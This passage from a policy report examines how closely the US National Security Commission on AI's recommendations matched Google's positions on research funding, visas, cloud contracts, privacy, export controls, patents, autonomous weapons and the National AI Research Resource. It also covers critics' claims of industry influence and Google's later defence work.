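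In October 2021, the month the commission closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private think tank on AI and competition with China. Bajraktari moved from the commission to run it, and Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, helped set it up. It hired at least a dozen of the commission's former staff. Schmidt modelled it on a Cold War project that the Rockefeller family funded and Henry Kissinger directed, and Kissinger lent his name to the new one. The Tech Transparency Project reported that Bajraktari said Schmidt and Kissinger liked the older project's "focus on a competitor".

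The think tank lets Schmidt continue the commission's work without a government appointment. It also depends on his money. In April 2024 it was a programme of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the same nonprofit that had invested in the Hillhouse feeder fund. Schmidt's 2022 disclosure about shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, had several filers, including Schmidt, his family trust and the nonprofit. Some of the money behind the think tank's advice on competing with China may therefore come from Chinese technology companies, and some from Alphabet.

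A private organisation has no duty to hold open meetings, and nobody has to appoint its members. FOIA and FACA do not cover it, so a group like EPIC could not use those laws to obtain its emails.

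## How closely did the recommendations match what Google wanted?

The final report has 16 chapters in two parts, one on how defence and intelligence agencies should use AI and the other on competition with China in research, talent and trade. By March 2021 Google had taken a public position on many of these subjects, though seldom in as much detail as the report. Its views appear in policy papers, comments to federal agencies, trade-body filings and executives' remarks. Lobbying disclosures add little, because companies must list the issues and bills they lobbied on but not which side they took.

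| Subject | What the commission recommended | Google's position by March 2021 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | $32 billion a year for non-defence AI by 2026 | No known target | Probably close |
| Skilled immigration | Easier visas and green cards, stricter vetting of some researchers | Against new visa limits; no known view on vetting | Close on visas |
| Pentagon purchasing | More commercial AI, and a pool of approved cloud companies | Cloud contracts open to several suppliers | Close |
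| Rules for AI companies | Very few | Existing law and self-regulation usually enough | Close |
| Privacy law | No comprehensive law | In favour of a federal law | Apart |
| Export controls | Targeted controls on chip-making equipment and some uses of AI chips | Its trade body opposed broad controls | Partial |
| Patents | A reform plan, since courts had been too strict | Fullest statement came later, and defended current law | Apart |
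| Autonomous weapons | No global ban | Would not build weapons; no known company view on a ban | Apart |

### Research money, visas and contracts

The commission wanted Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Spending in 2020 was about $1 billion. *Accelerating AI Innovation*, one of the commission's detailed plans, also proposed a National Technology Foundation, which would eventually spend $20 billion a year turning research into usable technology. Companies as well as universities could apply for its money.

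Google would have welcomed more research and more graduates, but it hardly needed the grants. By Google's own count, Alphabet had spent $105 billion on research and development in five years. Many others also wanted more funding for AI research. The Trump administration had already proposed raising non-defence AI research to $1.5 billion for 2021, and in December 2019 the Center for a New American Security called for $25 billion a year by 2025. The think tank was not entirely independent of the commission, since Moore and Work had led its AI task force.

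Some of the proposed spending went against Google's interests. The commission said the loss of professors to industry had weakened universities. It proposed fellowships to "stem the flow of researchers to industry" and five-year awards of about $5.5 million each for leading researchers at American universities and research institutes. Google was one of the companies hiring such people. The commission also proposed a public "open knowledge network", a large store of facts that AI systems could use, because only the biggest technology companies could afford to build one. Google already had one of the best known, the Knowledge Graph behind the fact boxes in its search results.

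The published list of research priorities is easier to judge than Moore's blacked-out matrix of 2019, though it is unclear how much of the matrix made it into the list. The list has 11 entries, including testing, privacy, resistance to attack and teamwork between people and machines. The commission said it had looked for important areas that might not attract much private investment. Testing fits that description better than the last entry, "more general AI", which Google's DeepMind was already pursuing with a great deal of private money.

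The commission wanted more visas and green cards for skilled workers and more freedom for them to change jobs. Pichai, Google's chief executive, had publicly objected when President Trump suspended several kinds of work visa in June 2020. But universities and most large technology companies held similar views, so this match is almost no evidence of Google's influence. The commission also wanted stricter visa checks on researchers with ties to foreign military institutions, but Google had no known position on this.

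Google's and the commission's proposals on government data overlap in a similar way. In comments to the White House budget office, Google (2020) urged federal agencies to open more datasets for AI development. A year later, the commission proposed paying teams of engineers to clean and release government data. However, Congress had put open training data on the commission's agenda in 2018, before the commission had any members.

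The match on cloud computing is more specific. When Google withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI contract in 2018, one of its complaints was that a single supplier would win all the work, and it said it would have bid for parts of the contract if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers. The commission later proposed a Pentagon platform for AI projects that would use "a pool of vetted cloud companies", according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security*. This suited Google better than Amazon or Microsoft, which had both kept competing for the whole contract. But Oracle had also fought the single award, and Amazon's Andy Jassy was on the commission. The Pentagon also had its own reason to change course, because lawsuits had delayed JEDI for years. It cancelled the contract in July 2021 and in December 2022 chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete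 for up to $9 billion of cloud work.

Many of the other purchasing proposals favoured smaller companies. The commission wanted the Pentagon to quadruple its contracts with early-stage technology firms over five years, and to let small companies share classified offices instead of building their own. Those measures would have created competitors for Google, although start-ups also rent computing power from cloud companies.

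### Privacy, oversight and export controls

Google generally wanted governments to add little new regulation. In *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, published in January 2019, it wrote that self-regulation and joint regulation with government would suffice "in the vast majority of instances", though it asked governments for guidance on five subjects, including safety, fairness and when a person should take part in a decision. In its 2020 comments to the budget office, Google asked agencies to try pilot programmes before writing rules, and to weigh the dangers of using AI against the dangers of doing without it. One of its examples was a drone that inspects wind turbines so that nobody has to climb them.

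The commission concentrated on the government's own use of AI. It recommended audits, public information about AI systems, ways for people to seek redress, and a task force on privacy and civil liberties. More concretely, it proposed requiring national security agencies to have a senior leader working full-time on responsible AI, and it called for formal risk assessments of AI systems involving people in the United States. None of this put much of a burden on companies selling AI to private customers. This suited Google, but it would have suited Microsoft, Amazon and almost any start-up just as well. The commission also had a reason to concentrate on public agencies, because its remit was national security.

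Privacy law is an exception to this pattern, because the commission asked for less than Google did. Google published a framework for federal privacy legislation in 2018, and Pichai called for a comprehensive law in 2019. Google's preferred law would probably have been weaker than the one privacy campaigners wanted, but the commission did not propose a comprehensive law. It mentioned national data protection legislation only as one place where the government should prioritize data security.

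Most of the evidence for Google's position on export controls comes from the Internet Association, a trade body it belonged to. When the Commerce Department was considering controls on "emerging technologies", the association's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) opposed broad ones. NSCAI's chapter on the subject, *Technology Protection*, shared some of that concern, warning that too much protection could "stifle innovation". But it also complained that the department had not named a single technology for the list that a 2018 law required.

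The commission's main proposal was to work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China the most advanced chip-making machines. It also wanted controls and reporting rules to stop buyers from using high-end American AI chips to violate human rights. Google had no known position on either proposal. It designs some of its own AI chips but does not sell the machines that make them, so the equipment controls would mainly have hurt other companies.

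### Patents and autonomous weapons

The sharpest disagreement over economic policy was about what inventors can patent. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alice v. CLS Bank* that merely carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. NSCAI's *Intellectual Property* (2021) said that American courts had "severely restricted" patents on software and biotechnology, and that inventors were keeping their work secret as a result. The commission feared that China would benefit, and asked the President to order a plan for reform.

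Google (2021), by contrast, told the patent office that the law had not stopped it from getting patents on AI or pushed it towards trade secrets. It held nearly 11,000 American patents related to AI. In a sample of its own applications, Google found no invention that the United States had refused as ineligible but Europe or China had accepted. It did find the reverse, including a deep learning invention that got a patent only in the United States. The company urged the patent office to reject the idea that the law had harmed investment in AI.

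Google filed those comments in October 2021, seven months after the final report, so they are not proof of what it wanted while the commission was working. But its interest was longstanding. It had commented on the same area of law in January 2017, and it had been involved in hundreds of patent cases, mainly as a defendant. *Alice* made weak claims easier to defeat early. One example was a lawsuit over the use of live traffic information in Google Maps. Before the final report, the Internet Association (2019) and three other trade groups had asked the patent office to renew its focus on technical training, a much milder request than changing the law.

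Google's experience may not apply to a small company with fewer lawyers, but the commission's evidence on AI was also thin. It cited six court cases as examples of critical inventions denied protection. Four concerned medical tests or biotechnology, and only two concerned software. Either way, the patent chapter doesn't look like Google's work.

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. NSCAI said the armed forces could use them lawfully if the weapons were properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator had authorised their use. It said a worldwide ban was "neither feasible nor currently in the interests of the United States". The commission preferred international standards, talks with rivals about the risk of escalation, and a clear commitment that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

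Google's AI Principles ruled out weapons work at the time. This did not strictly contradict the commission, because a company can refuse to build something without wanting governments to outlaw it. DeepMind had gone further in 2018 by signing a pledge, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for strong international laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Google's 2019 governance paper also presented treaties in general favourably, citing agreements on nuclear technology and outer space as ways to set shared expectations.

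The 15 commissioners reached consensus on the final report, according to NSCAI. Moore, still a Google executive, therefore accepted a weapons policy that Google would not then have helped carry out and a patent chapter that it soon contradicted. This is some evidence that he was not there to defend Google's positions. However, he may also have accepted passages he disliked for the sake of a unanimous report, and the consensus would not show any such bargaining.

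### The National AI Research Resource

Training a large AI model takes more computing power than most universities can afford. The commission proposed to narrow this "compute divide" with a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give approved researchers and students computing time, data, teaching materials and technical help. It advised against building a government data centre, because of the high initial cost, and favoured partnerships with companies. Congress would initially provide $30 million a year for staff and cloud services, and private partners would add to it.

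Cloud companies could gain from this because the government would buy some of their computing time, and students would learn on their systems and might choose them again at work. The money was tiny for Google. $30 million would cover about half a day of Alphabet's average spending on research and development. A shared resource could also help universities keep researchers whom Google might otherwise have hired.

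Others had proposed the idea before the commission did. The 20-year research plan that Moore's working group heard about in May 2019 called for national AI infrastructure when it came out that August. By March 2020, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy of Stanford University were campaigning for a "national research cloud". The commission recommended a task force and pilot that same month. When members of Congress introduced a bill in June to create a task force, Google, Amazon and leading universities backed it. The academic campaign also had a link to Google, as Li had been chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud until 2018, when the company chose Moore to lead its cloud AI group.

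Congress created the task force through the defence law for fiscal year 2021. The government appointed its 12 members in June 2021, with equal numbers from federal agencies, universities and private organisations. Moore and Li were among them, and Moore was the only member then employed by a large cloud company. As a commissioner, he had helped recommend the task force, and he then sat on it while working for a possible supplier. That is a clearer overlap of roles than anything in his 2019 emails, although he was one of 12 members and the task force could not award contracts.

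The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups in New York, told the task force in 2021 that renting capacity from the big cloud companies would strengthen the companies whose dominance the plan was meant to offset. The task force's final report, in January 2023, recommended a mix of commercial and academic computing and estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The average per year was about 14 times the commission's annual figure.

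The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the NAIRR in January 2024 with other federal agencies and about 25 outside partners, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies donated much of their support, including $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft, so at this stage they gained contact with researchers more than income. In 2025 the Trump administration backed the resource in its AI Action Plan, and the foundation invited bids to run a longer-term operations centre. A bill to make the NAIRR permanent, first introduced in 2023, had not passed by then. Google got a version of what it had supported, as did most of its competitors and the universities that had asked for it first.

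### Did the commission serve the technology industry?

Meredith Whittaker had helped organise the protests against Project Maven at Google and later became faculty director of AI Now. In November 2021 she told WIRED that the commission was "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" whose proposals could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, told WIRED that the commission's recommendations leaned heavily towards using AI rather than restraining it, and that it had failed to propose a comprehensive privacy law or concrete rights for people harmed by AI. EPIC had asked for "express, binding limits" in its comments on the draft report. In *Playing Both Sides* (2022), Winters added that the companies represented on the commission "stand to profit" from its advice, and that the proposed spending lacked safeguards against wasting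 public money on private AI suppliers.

Winters also wrote that the commission had made no specific recommendations to Congress to protect individuals. That goes too far, because the commission proposed risk assessments, and Winters had earlier supported some of its ideas. His broader point is stronger, because the commission gave detailed budgets for AI research but proposed few limits on companies.

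Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, answered that most of the members came from outside the technology industry, that lawmakers and government agencies had chosen them, and that the commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics as well as foreign allies. His first claim is correct if "the technology industry" means the large companies, which supplied only five of the 15 members even counting Schmidt. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman exaggerated when she described the members, in Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security*, as "basically current and former CEOs and other senior managers" from big technology companies.

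There was a good case for including some of these people, because a commission on military AI needs members who know how companies train models, run data centres and recruit engineers, and few officials had done any of that. But the commission could have heard from such experts as witnesses instead of giving them votes, and no commissioner came from a civil liberties group such as EPIC. A panel like that could easily favour the industry without any company directing it, because its members already agreed that the country should adopt more AI, and faster.

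### Google's position since 2025

When Google removed its list of banned uses from the AI Principles in February 2025, it also changed its public argument. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. The commission had made much the same argument in 2021. The new Principles still refer to human oversight, international law and human rights, but they no longer explicitly rule out weapons.

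Google's Pentagon work grew soon afterwards. In July 2025 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for military and civilian staff, with a government version of Google's Gemini as its first model. The commission had recommended this kind of commercial AI for office work. Neither project is in itself a weapons contract, so the change in the Principles matters mainly for what Google could agree to next.

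Google's wider policy requests have changed less. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for the AI Action Plan, it asked for continued research funding, easier government purchasing of AI and cloud services, and a federal approach to AI that would override differing state laws. It criticised the Biden administration's latest export rules for burdening American cloud companies. It also wanted broad access to the procedure for challenging wrongly granted patents, which is consistent with its defence of *Alice*.

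In June 2026 Google published another policy paper. According to *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026), the company rejected both very restrictive rules and an unregulated "Wild West" in that paper. Google was telling the government something similar in 2020.

Google has therefore moved closer to the commission's position on military work, while keeping its own views on patents. Other AI companies have made similar changes. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. Google changed its Principles nearly four years after the commission's final report, when its competitors were already seeking defence work. That competition probably explains the decision better than the commission's writings do.
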